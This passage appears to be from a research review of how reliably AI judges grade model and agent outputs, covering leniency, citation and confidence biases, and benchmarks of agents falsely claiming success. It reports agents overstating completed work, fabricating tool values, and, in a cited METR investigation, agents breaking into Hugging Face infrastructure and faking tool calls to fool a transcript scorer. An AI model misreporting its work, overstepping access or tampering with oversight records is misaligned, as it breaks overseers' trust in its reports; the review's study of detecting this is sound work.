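The validators saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, but could not run code. The study shows that judges can be lenient even when they have much of the evidence, but it does not measure how much more lenient they become without it. The prompt attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged agreement, though it included a warning that the feedback might be invalid.

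Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then added a reference answer at different positions in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, and human labels for a subset generally supported the changes. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it is not a typical error rate for judges without references. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

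Even moderate leniency in a judge can distort a score when most answers are wrong. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) covers 4,530 answers by six systems to 755 questions from research on perovskite solar cells. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Without the answer key, neither of two small open-weight judges could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. With the key, the smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the right ones. Because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about four to one, these errors raised the reported accuracy from 20.4% to 32.5%.

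*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) compared AI judges' scores with 20,000 human judgments in eight languages and found that the judges were biased towards higher scores. *Judging the Judges* (2024) also reported leniency. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses without a reference, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. High ratings of general quality are weaker evidence of leniency than cases where a judge accepts an error, because there may be no correct rating to compare them with.

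### Showing the judge the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might show this reasoning to a judge that has no reference answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether this helps in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Each judge saw a question with either the final answer alone or the answer and its reasoning. The table gives the share of wrong answers, calculated from the published rates, that four judges accepted on 500 factual questions.

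| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small model, misled Qwen3-8B itself when it was the judge, but helped DeepSeek and Claude find errors. Claude also became much stricter, rejecting 44% of correct answers, up from 9%. Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, led all four judges to accept most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that this reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong. If so, testing a judge on a weak model's answers may overestimate how well it will judge a strong model's.

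Reasoning can contain real evidence, so these results do not isolate the effect of presentation. To isolate it, the researchers kept the questions and answers the same and inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. With the statements at the beginning, DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, it must have rejected nearly all the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate hardly changed, and it still passed 92.8% of the answers.

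Making the inserted statements false usually lowered pass rates further, but the number of false statements had no consistent effect. GPT-4o passed 13.4% of answers when one statement was false and 23.4% when all four were. A remark about the Earth's orbit is very poor evidence that an answer about something else is wrong, though a judge might reasonably trust a model less if its reasoning wanders.

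### Confidence, hedging and invented citations

Invented citations seem to sway recent judges more than confident wording does. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In one set of 500 pairs, a language model made the wrong answer assertive and the right one hesitant. In another, it added made-up studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

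| Judge | Confident wrong answer, hedged right one | Wrong answer with invented citations | Same citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Warning the judge about the bias in advance worked better than having it review its verdict afterwards. On the citation pairs, the warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the review corrected 28. In its reviews, Claude typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, yet still concluded that the verdict was unbiased.

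Yin and colleagues did not report results for unaltered pairs, so some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with the citations. But Claude scored 99.0% on other pairs from the same source, which suggests that it knew most of the answers. This makes the experiment limited evidence about criteria a judge cannot check, because a judge that knows the truth can resist confident wording more easily than one marking an obscure rainfall figure.

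*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) offers some support for this. It tested eight typed decision models and seven ordinary judges with cues such as citations, emotional tone and claims about what most people prefer. Typed decision models, most of which are adapted language models, return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In most of the tests, the cues mainly changed verdicts the decision model had been unsure about. But some effects were large. When the better answer was in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary judges released in 2026 were less biased overall than the decision models.

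Lukassen and colleagues put invented citations on the better answer in some prompts and on the worse one in others, because if only wrong answers had citations, a judge that distrusts citations would choose the right answers and appear unbiased. They also sent each original prompt twice, because judges sometimes change their verdicts for no apparent reason. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when a citation is added and 4% when the same prompt is repeated, they attribute only the difference of 8 percentage points to the citation.

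In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations across 220,564 prompts. In all seven models taken together, any citation raised the error rate, which they call the hallucination rate. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Simple trust in authority would not explain this, because a model that accepted every cited claim would do better on the true ones. The prestige of the cited journal or venue made almost no difference. Legal claims were less affected than general knowledge claims. The models were responding to claims rather than marking rubrics, so the effects may differ in size for an AI judge.

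The effect of confident wording also depends on the judge's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted outcomes by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt. The shift was at most 2 points under the most resistant prompt and 8 to 14 points under the most susceptible one.

In older experiments, wording and labels affected judges more. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews earlier findings that judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and gave higher scores to appeals to authority, even when the prompt warned against this. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labelling an answer as an expert's made GPT-4o favour it over one labelled as an ordinary person's. The newer judges' good results with hedged answers suggest that the penalty for uncertainty has shrunk, at least when the judge can compare a right answer with a wrong one. A rubric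 judge usually sees only one response, and when it grades an agent's closing message, its only evidence may be a confident "I ran it".

### Human raters and assertive answers

People are also less likely to notice errors in confident text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer in a cautious, normal or assertive style, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves to better estimate the true error rate.

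| Style | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers' own check matters because the instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. Cautious answers, for example, tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their error rates are approximate, but the two sets of rates clearly trend in opposite directions. The table excludes refusals.

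These raters, too, could check facts, since their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Assertive wording may have made them less inclined to do so. Raters may therefore not use evidence even when they have access to it, and human verdicts may not be a reliable standard for a judge's factual accuracy unless someone has made sure that the raters checked.

### Judges that reject correct answers

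Other judges make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that human raters considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered incorrect. Some of the rejected answers agreed with the facts but were less specific than the judge required. This judge was strict about completeness, which is a different problem from being unable to check an answer.

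Tu and colleagues found even stricter judges on grade-school mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the problems correctly, but when the judges saw no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected about a third of the correct answers and GLM-4-Z1-32B rejected 57%. If such verdicts were used as training rewards, a model would often get no reward for correct answers.

The prompt probably explains part of this strictness. It told judges to reply with only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and only "uncertain" otherwise, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a rejection. A judge that had no chance to work through the arithmetic could honestly say "uncertain" without believing the answer was wrong.

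Instructions may also help explain why Kumar and colleagues' blind judges were so severe and Jain and colleagues' validators so lenient. The judges had to look for defects, while the validators had to choose between "valid" and "invalid". But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and evidence, so comparing them cannot establish that the instructions caused the difference. A direct test would be to give one judge the same items and evidence in two conditions, asking it to find errors in one and to confirm that the criterion is met in the other.

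## Comparisons between judges' verdicts and what agents actually did

Agents often describe their own work in their final message, as the model in the rainfall example does when it writes "I ran it". In an early study of such claims, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported that OpenAI's model claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. A judge that saw only the answer would have found a plausible account of a test, but a list of the model's tools would have been enough to refute it.

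To measure how often judges accept claims like this, researchers need a record that does not depend on the agent's words. Some compare the final state of a database with the state the task required. Others search the log of tool calls, or plant a faulty tool result so that they know what the agent received.

### False success in two benchmarks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used two benchmarks in which a program checks the final state. The larger one, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent changes records through tools. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The program had scored 8,146 of them as successes and 1,730 as failures.

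Some agents admit that they could not help, so a failed run is not always a false success. Advani sorted the failures by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of text patterns. One list covered claims of completion, such as "has been processed" or "all set", and the other covered admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani counted a failure as a false success if it matched only the first list, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as ambiguous otherwise. In a sample of 200 failures from the two clear groups, human labels matched the pattern-based ones 91.5% of the time.

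| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody can contradict them, but Advani offers this as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too and produced only 15 false successes. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have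 worked without checking whether it had.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents do errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not need text patterns to identify its claim. Advani excluded the two agent designs, out of four, that never wrote "fail", as well as runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had reported success. By the paper's counts, the other two designs reported success 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false. They ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

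### Five judges under five prompts

Advani then tested whether judges could tell false successes from true ones on tau2-bench. Each judge read a run, reported whether the agent had completed the task, and rated its own confidence in that verdict. The table shows the judges' AUROC for separating about 95 false successes from about 105 true ones.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
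|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Agent's messages removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Whole run and task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No configuration scored above 0.65, even when the prompt warned that agents sometimes claim to have finished a task without having acted. Each figure comes from so few runs that differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance, but the scores are clearly poor overall.

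The last row is the most surprising because the task specification lists the actions the agent was supposed to take, so the judge could have compared that list with the tool calls. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it, but that depends on how much of the tool record they received. For the classifiers described below, Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters and each call's arguments to 200. If the judges read the same shortened text, they lacked some of the evidence, as in Ma and colleagues' car-rental case, where the vehicle ID was missing.

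Confident wording appears to explain part of the failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 rated task completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent's wording claimed success than when it admitted failure. Part of that difference is reasonable, since an agent that says it could not help has usually not helped. But relying on wording becomes a problem when the judge has to tell apart runs that all sound successful.

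Removing the agent's closing message raised AUROC for four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08 each. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. This change in wording alone led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each to change their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%).

Advani presents the AppWorld result as a second failure to detect false success, but the test cannot show this because the agent had failed in all 200 runs, 100 of them false successes and 100 honest failures. The best of three judges reached an AUROC of only 0.537, but a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.274 and 0.368, which means it rated failure as more likely when the agent had admitted failing. It could have scored in this range even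 if all its verdicts were correct. A fair test would also need some successful AppWorld runs.

### Why word counts did better

Advani also trained simple classifiers to find false successes. One counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives more weight to those rare across the collection, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, such classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, where they counted the names of tool calls, the best one reached 0.95. A fine-tuned language model with 184 million parameters did no better on either benchmark.

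On tau2-bench, the classifier's most useful features included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". A judge without labelled examples tends to treat these phrases as signs that the work is done. The classifier was trained on the outcomes, and in this collection the phrases were more common in false successes. On AppWorld, sequences of calls that only read data, such as repeated requests for a list of payments, predicted a false claim, while repeated attempts to place an order predicted an honest admission of failure.

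Advani selected false successes whose closing messages contained such phrases, but did not select true successes that way. This selection alone can raise the AUROC of a rule that flags the phrases. If every false success contained one of the phrases but only 60% of true successes did, the rule would have an AUROC of 0.7, even if wording had no connection with outcome among runs that use the phrases. The selection also works against any judge that takes confident wording as a sign of success.

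To check this, Advani deleted the classifier's 30 most important features and retrained it, which lowered AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. This test used a random split, so runs of the same task could appear in both training and test data, and the remaining features may include close substitutes for the deleted ones. Without the closing message, AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. However, agents often report progress as they go, so earlier messages may contain similar phrases.

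The third check uses AppWorld, where the labels come from a database field and the features from tool calls, so the two share no text. This removes the circularity but changes the question, because the classifier is now separating failed agents that claimed success from failed agents that admitted failure. None of the checks shows how much of the 0.83 would remain if Advani had chosen true successes with the same kind of closing message.

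The practical advantage over judges is also smaller than the paper suggests. When reviewers look at the 10% of tau2-bench runs that the classifier ranks highest, they find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they look at are false alarms. Advani gives 13% as the corresponding figure for the best judge, and concludes that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many false successes for the same effort. But the published figures imply that the two were tested on very different mixtures:

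share of false successes = precision × share flagged / recall

This gives a false-success share of 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. If 45% of the runs are false successes, a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them, compared with the 13% this judge found. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier still ranked runs better than the judge did, subject to the doubt about selection.

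A classifier trained on airline runs reached an AUROC of at most about 0.7 on retail runs, and one trained on retail runs did no better on airline runs. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the best AUROC to 0.83, but someone has to check real outcomes to produce those labels. In the rewriting test, all 50 runs fitted the definition of false success once their closing messages claimed success, but the classifier gave only 10 of them a probability above one half.

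A score of this kind also cannot show that a particular refund exists, because a classifier that reads the closing message gives "your refund of $245 has been processed" the same score whether or not the payment succeeded. Advani recommends using the score to choose runs for human review and, when more is at stake, comparing the run directly with the state of the environment.

### Newer judges and complete transcripts

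Most of Advani's five judges were already old when the paper appeared in June 2026. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the highest score. Two cases in *GAUGE* (2026), a study of when to trust judges in tests with simulated users, give mixed evidence on what has changed since.

In one case, a customer asked a shop's agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple shirt. One pending order was unchanged, but the agent reported that both modifications were complete, and the customer was satisfied. Two automated ratings of the conversation were 7 out of 7, and a panel of people rated it 5.5. In the other case, an airline agent made a rebooking that did not match the task. One automated rating was 7 out of 7, but GPT-5.4 rated the conversation 1.

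*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides rates for newer judges. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with a model's output, one criterion and a human label. In 843 items, the output is a coding agent's full transcript. These transcripts average 49,400 tokens (word fragments). Two groups of people independently labelled the whole benchmark and agreed on 90.4% of items. The researchers then settled the disagreements.

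For claimed actions, the annotators' instructions do not accept a plan as proof that the agent acted, and they require the annotator to inspect both the tool call and the result where it matters. Annotators also cannot assign a "met" label just because they see no violation. The table gives balanced accuracy on the coding transcripts for six of the 18 judges.

| Judge | All coding criteria | Criteria about tool use |
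|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.894 | 0.897 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.865 | 0.903 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.850 | 0.818 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.830 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.740 | 0.647 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.723 | 0.592 |

The two human groups averaged 0.905 against the final labels, so the best judge came close to them. On research reports, which are much shorter, Gemini's 0.947 slightly exceeded the human average of 0.945. The tool-use scores are less certain than the overall ones because only about 92 coding criteria concern tool use. Of all 843 coding criteria, 145 are unmet. If tool-use criteria fail at the same rate, about 16 of them are unmet, and one extra mistake on those would lower a judge's tool-use score by roughly three points.

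These results look far better than Advani's, but the two studies measure different things. Peng and colleagues' labels come from people who read the same transcript as the judge. If a tool wrongly reported success, the people and the judge could make the same mistake, and the benchmark would count the judge's verdict as correct. The researchers also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify from the material. RuVerBench therefore shows that recent judges can read long records well when the record contains the answer.

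Judges can make mistakes even when they have the evidence they need. In one example, condensed from a real item, an agent's system prompt told it never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. The agent refused to paste a key and cited the rule as its reason. The criterion required the agent not to quote or paraphrase its system prompt, but the judge passed the response because the refusal was correct. The judge could see the system prompt, so it had failed to apply the criterion.

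The strongest judges erred in different ways on the coding transcripts. GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional steps as required, whereas Gemini and Claude Opus sometimes overlooked missing steps, a more dangerous error when an agent claims work it did not do. On average, only about a fifth of these judges' errors overlapped, so a second judge from another developer could catch some of the first judge's mistakes.

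Judges' scores also depend on how they are prompted. On a fifth of the benchmark, a prompt that required explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Putting four or five criteria into one request lowered every tested model's score on the coding transcripts, often by ten points or more.

### Claims to have read every file

Recent studies of overstated work do not rely on the judge to discover what happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection fit in every commercial model's context, so an agent had no technical reason to skip files. The prompts applied no pressure to lie and instructed the agent to report how it had scoped the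 review.

A program checked which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result, which is a lenient test. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the transcript. It only had to decide whether the report falsely claimed that the agent had read every file, disclosed the gap, or did not mention it.

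| Model | Runs that missed at least one file | Of these: claimed a complete reading | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Of the 1,140 runs, 67.9% were incomplete, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, meaning the agent either made a false claim or did not mention the gap. The misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

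In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statement. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but had opened only 136 of them. A judge applying a criterion such as "states accurately what it reviewed" would catch both cases if it had a list of the files each agent opened. Without that list, it would have no direct evidence of either gap.

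Runs that falsely claimed a complete reading missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. In a separate experiment on six models, requiring the agents to delegate work to subagents cut explicit false claims from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, mainly because more reviews were complete. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share that was misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

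When the researchers repeated each of the judge's 774 verdicts eight times, 91.1% were unanimous. This shows that the verdicts were consistent but not necessarily correct, although the program had already settled the factual part of the question. The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. The researchers designed five scenarios to make thorough reviewing difficult, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe demanding reviews and should not be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards appearing to complete a task, and OpenAI has given a similar explanation for o3's false claims.

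### Values that the tool never returned

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote the tool results themselves, so they know what their agents received. Each test asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only a tool can supply. The model has to call the tool, which returns nothing usable no matter how often the model retries. Therefore, no value in the response can be a valid answer from the tool.

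The researchers called a response dishonest if it presented a value without warning that the value might be unreliable, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. When prompted to base its answer on the tool's result, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.1% of the 688 tests in the main analysis. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled a problem.

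| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the required field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

Responses that repeated the unusable content as if it were the answer also counted as fabrication. Some of the 45.3% may therefore have only repeated the word "REDACTED", which would mislead a user much less than an invented balance.

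The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the question, the tool's result, the response and a description of what the tool could do. It needed the description to recognise honest refusals. In 336 further tests, the question asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so an agent that declined for that reason was telling the truth. A judge without the description could not verify that reason and labelled such refusals dishonest. A human annotator rejected all ten of these labels in the validation sample, so the researchers excluded the 336 tests from the main analysis.

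Instructing the model to write a line stating that retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the model wrote "FAILED", its response was honest more than 99% of the time. A simple program can read that line, but the line is still the model's own account. Since every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, the experiment could not measure how often the model would report failure after a good result.

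Three other models also fabricated more when the prompt told them to rely on the tool. The researchers tested older models and checked the judge's labels on only 30 items, so the results do not establish how often the newest agents behave this way.

### What the transcript and the final state can settle

Both September studies gave the judge the record it needed to answer its question. A rubric's author likewise has to decide which record the judge needs for each criterion.

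| Criterion | Is the transcript enough? | Is the final state enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | Yes, if it includes the tool results | No |
| The agent confirmed the customer's identity before the refund | Yes | Usually not |
| The refund went through | Only if the payment tool reports reliably | Yes |
| The agent changed every pending order | Only if the agent looked up all of them | Yes |
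| The agent checked every step of a proof | No | No |

An agent can reach the correct final state without following the required procedure. Advani cites an analysis by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) of runs that an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. In between 27% and 78% of them, the agent broke a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. A program that compares databases would pass all of these runs, because the violations appear only in the transcript.

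*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the errors of judges that use screenshots to evaluate agents operating phone apps. Judges sometimes reject a successful run because the change, such as a deleted database item, does not show on the screen. They also accept failed runs because the last screen resembles the right one. A judge that can query the app's data could resolve many such cases.

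Neither record is enough to check the last criterion in the table. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error, in some runs the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form, and reported checking the argument line by line. The transcript shows that the model received the file's text, but not that it checked each step as written. The best available evidence is indirect, namely whether the agent finds planted errors.

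A judge that relies on a transcript is still relying on the agent's word if the agent can alter the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

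## Experiments that give the judge search, code execution or system access

A judge with tools can look up a fact, run a piece of code or inspect the system where an agent worked. It then depends less on the agent's account of events, and less on a transcript that the agent may have altered. You and colleagues describe the work of such a judge as a loop, which replaces the single step ŷ = J(x, C):

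aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is everything the judge has at step t, starting with the response and its context. The judge's policy, π, picks the next check, aₜ, such as a search or a database query. Ω carries out the check and returns a result, oₜ, and u adds it to sₜ. After the last check, at step T, the judge applies the rule g to everything it has to reach a verdict.

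Tool results can give a judge evidence that was in neither x nor C, so the limit on blind judges need not apply to a judge with tools. The judge can still choose the wrong check, or reach the wrong verdict after a good one, and both mistakes have occurred in experiments.

### Three checking procedures

To check facts by search, a judge first splits the response into claims. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, turning "the published 809 mm" into a sentence that names the town and the kind of average. Then it searches the web for each claim and compares the claim with the results. In the rainfall example, this can settle whether the published figure is right (criterion (b)). The judge has to find a figure for the same place and years, because a station's average depends on the period it covers.

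To check code, a judge copies the script and its data into an isolated environment, runs the script, and sees whether it finishes. It can also test the script on a small input with a known answer. If a file holds readings of 700, 800 and 900 mm, for example, the script should return 800. Running the script on the user's file settles criterion (c), provided the judge has that file and the same library versions as the user.

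The third procedure applies when an agent was supposed to change files or a database. The judge works out from the task what state they should now be in, then queries the system and compares the result. For example, after a refund request, it looks for the refund in the payment records.

None of this settles criterion (d), whether the model ran the script before reporting. If the judge runs the script now and gets 790 mm, that shows only that the reported 812 mm did not come from running this version of the script on this file. An output file timestamped before the report would be better evidence, though less direct than the record of tool calls.

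### Search and code execution for comparing two answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, added search and code execution to existing judges. These judges compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, so a random choice is right half the time.

The system selects tools by having a language model answer questions about each of the two responses, such as whether running code might help to check it. Depending on the answers, the system runs a web fact-checker, a code interpreter, or a version of the interpreter with instructions to check mathematics. It then gives the model both responses and the tools' conclusions, and prompts it for a preference. If no tool looks useful, the system uses the ordinary judge's verdict. If a tool looks useful for only one response, the system chooses at random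 between using the tools and using the ordinary judge.

To test fact-checking, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers, then put errors into one answer of each pair. When GPT-4o was only asked which answer was better, it picked the correct one 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. But with a more elaborate prompt, ArenaHard, which has GPT-4o write its own answer before comparing the pair, it picked correctly 78% of the time without the tools and 80% with them.

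The system fell back on the ordinary judge in at most 2.2% of cases on its three target tasks. The 81% and 80% results therefore come from nearly the same system, and the size of the gain depends almost entirely on which judge the tools replaced. A developer who had already improved the prompt would have gained two points from the tools. With the right prompt, GPT-4o may have been able to supply many of these facts without search, in which case search would matter more for obscure facts, such as the rainfall of a small town.

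People did slightly worse than the tool-using system. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair and were right 76.8% of the time on average when they expressed a preference. They called 18% of the pairs a tie. Excluding ties probably removes the pairs they found hardest, so the comparison, if anything, favors the people.

Code execution made a larger difference. Findeis and colleagues took 310 competition programming problems and paired a correct solution to each with a GPT-4 solution that failed. Judges without tools preferred the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that these judges favoured text that resembled their own. With tools, a simple GPT-3.5 judge improved from 31% to 71% and the ArenaHard judge from 38% to 72%. Even when they could run both programs, these judges still picked the broken one in more than a quarter of cases,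 so they are not yet a dependable check on criterion (c).

The tools gave mixed results in mathematics. The tool-using system beat ArenaHard on one collection, RewardMATH. But on 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had previously got wrong, it was right about 56% of the time, and ArenaHard without tools beat every version of it. One possible reason is that running code checks the arithmetic but not whether the model understood the question. A model that misunderstands a word problem can write a correct program for the wrong calculation.

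Tools can also make a good judge worse. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges scored above 97% without tools, adding code execution lowered agreement by up to 9 points. On chat and safety questions, which the tools were not meant for, the system fell back on the ordinary judge 73.9% of the time, and agreement fell by less than 2 points. The researchers read 30 of the system's failures. In 9, it had chosen the wrong tool, for instance by fact-checking the answers when the right choice was the answer that refused a harmful request. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without the tools.

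A second experiment suggests that search matters more when a response makes technical claims. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini rated the reasoning that models wrote while working on programming tasks. The judge could search the web to verify details in the reasoning, such as how a library function behaves. Removing this verification step lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.481, slightly below chance, on reasoning about repairs to real software, and by 0.04 to 0.08 on the other three collections of reasoning. The largest drop is the least certain, because only 21 of the 111 pieces of reasoning in that collection were correct.

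Li and colleagues also examined 1,069 cases in which three older evaluators that could not look anything up had misjudged a piece of reasoning. A language model sorted the cases by cause, and human reviewers accepted its diagnosis in 61 of 65 sampled cases. Of the mistakes caused by a lack of evidence, 85.4% were acceptances of faulty reasoning, which resembles the leniency that Jain and colleagues found in their validators. Even with search, the new judge was not accurate. Its highest AUROC on any collection was 0.718.

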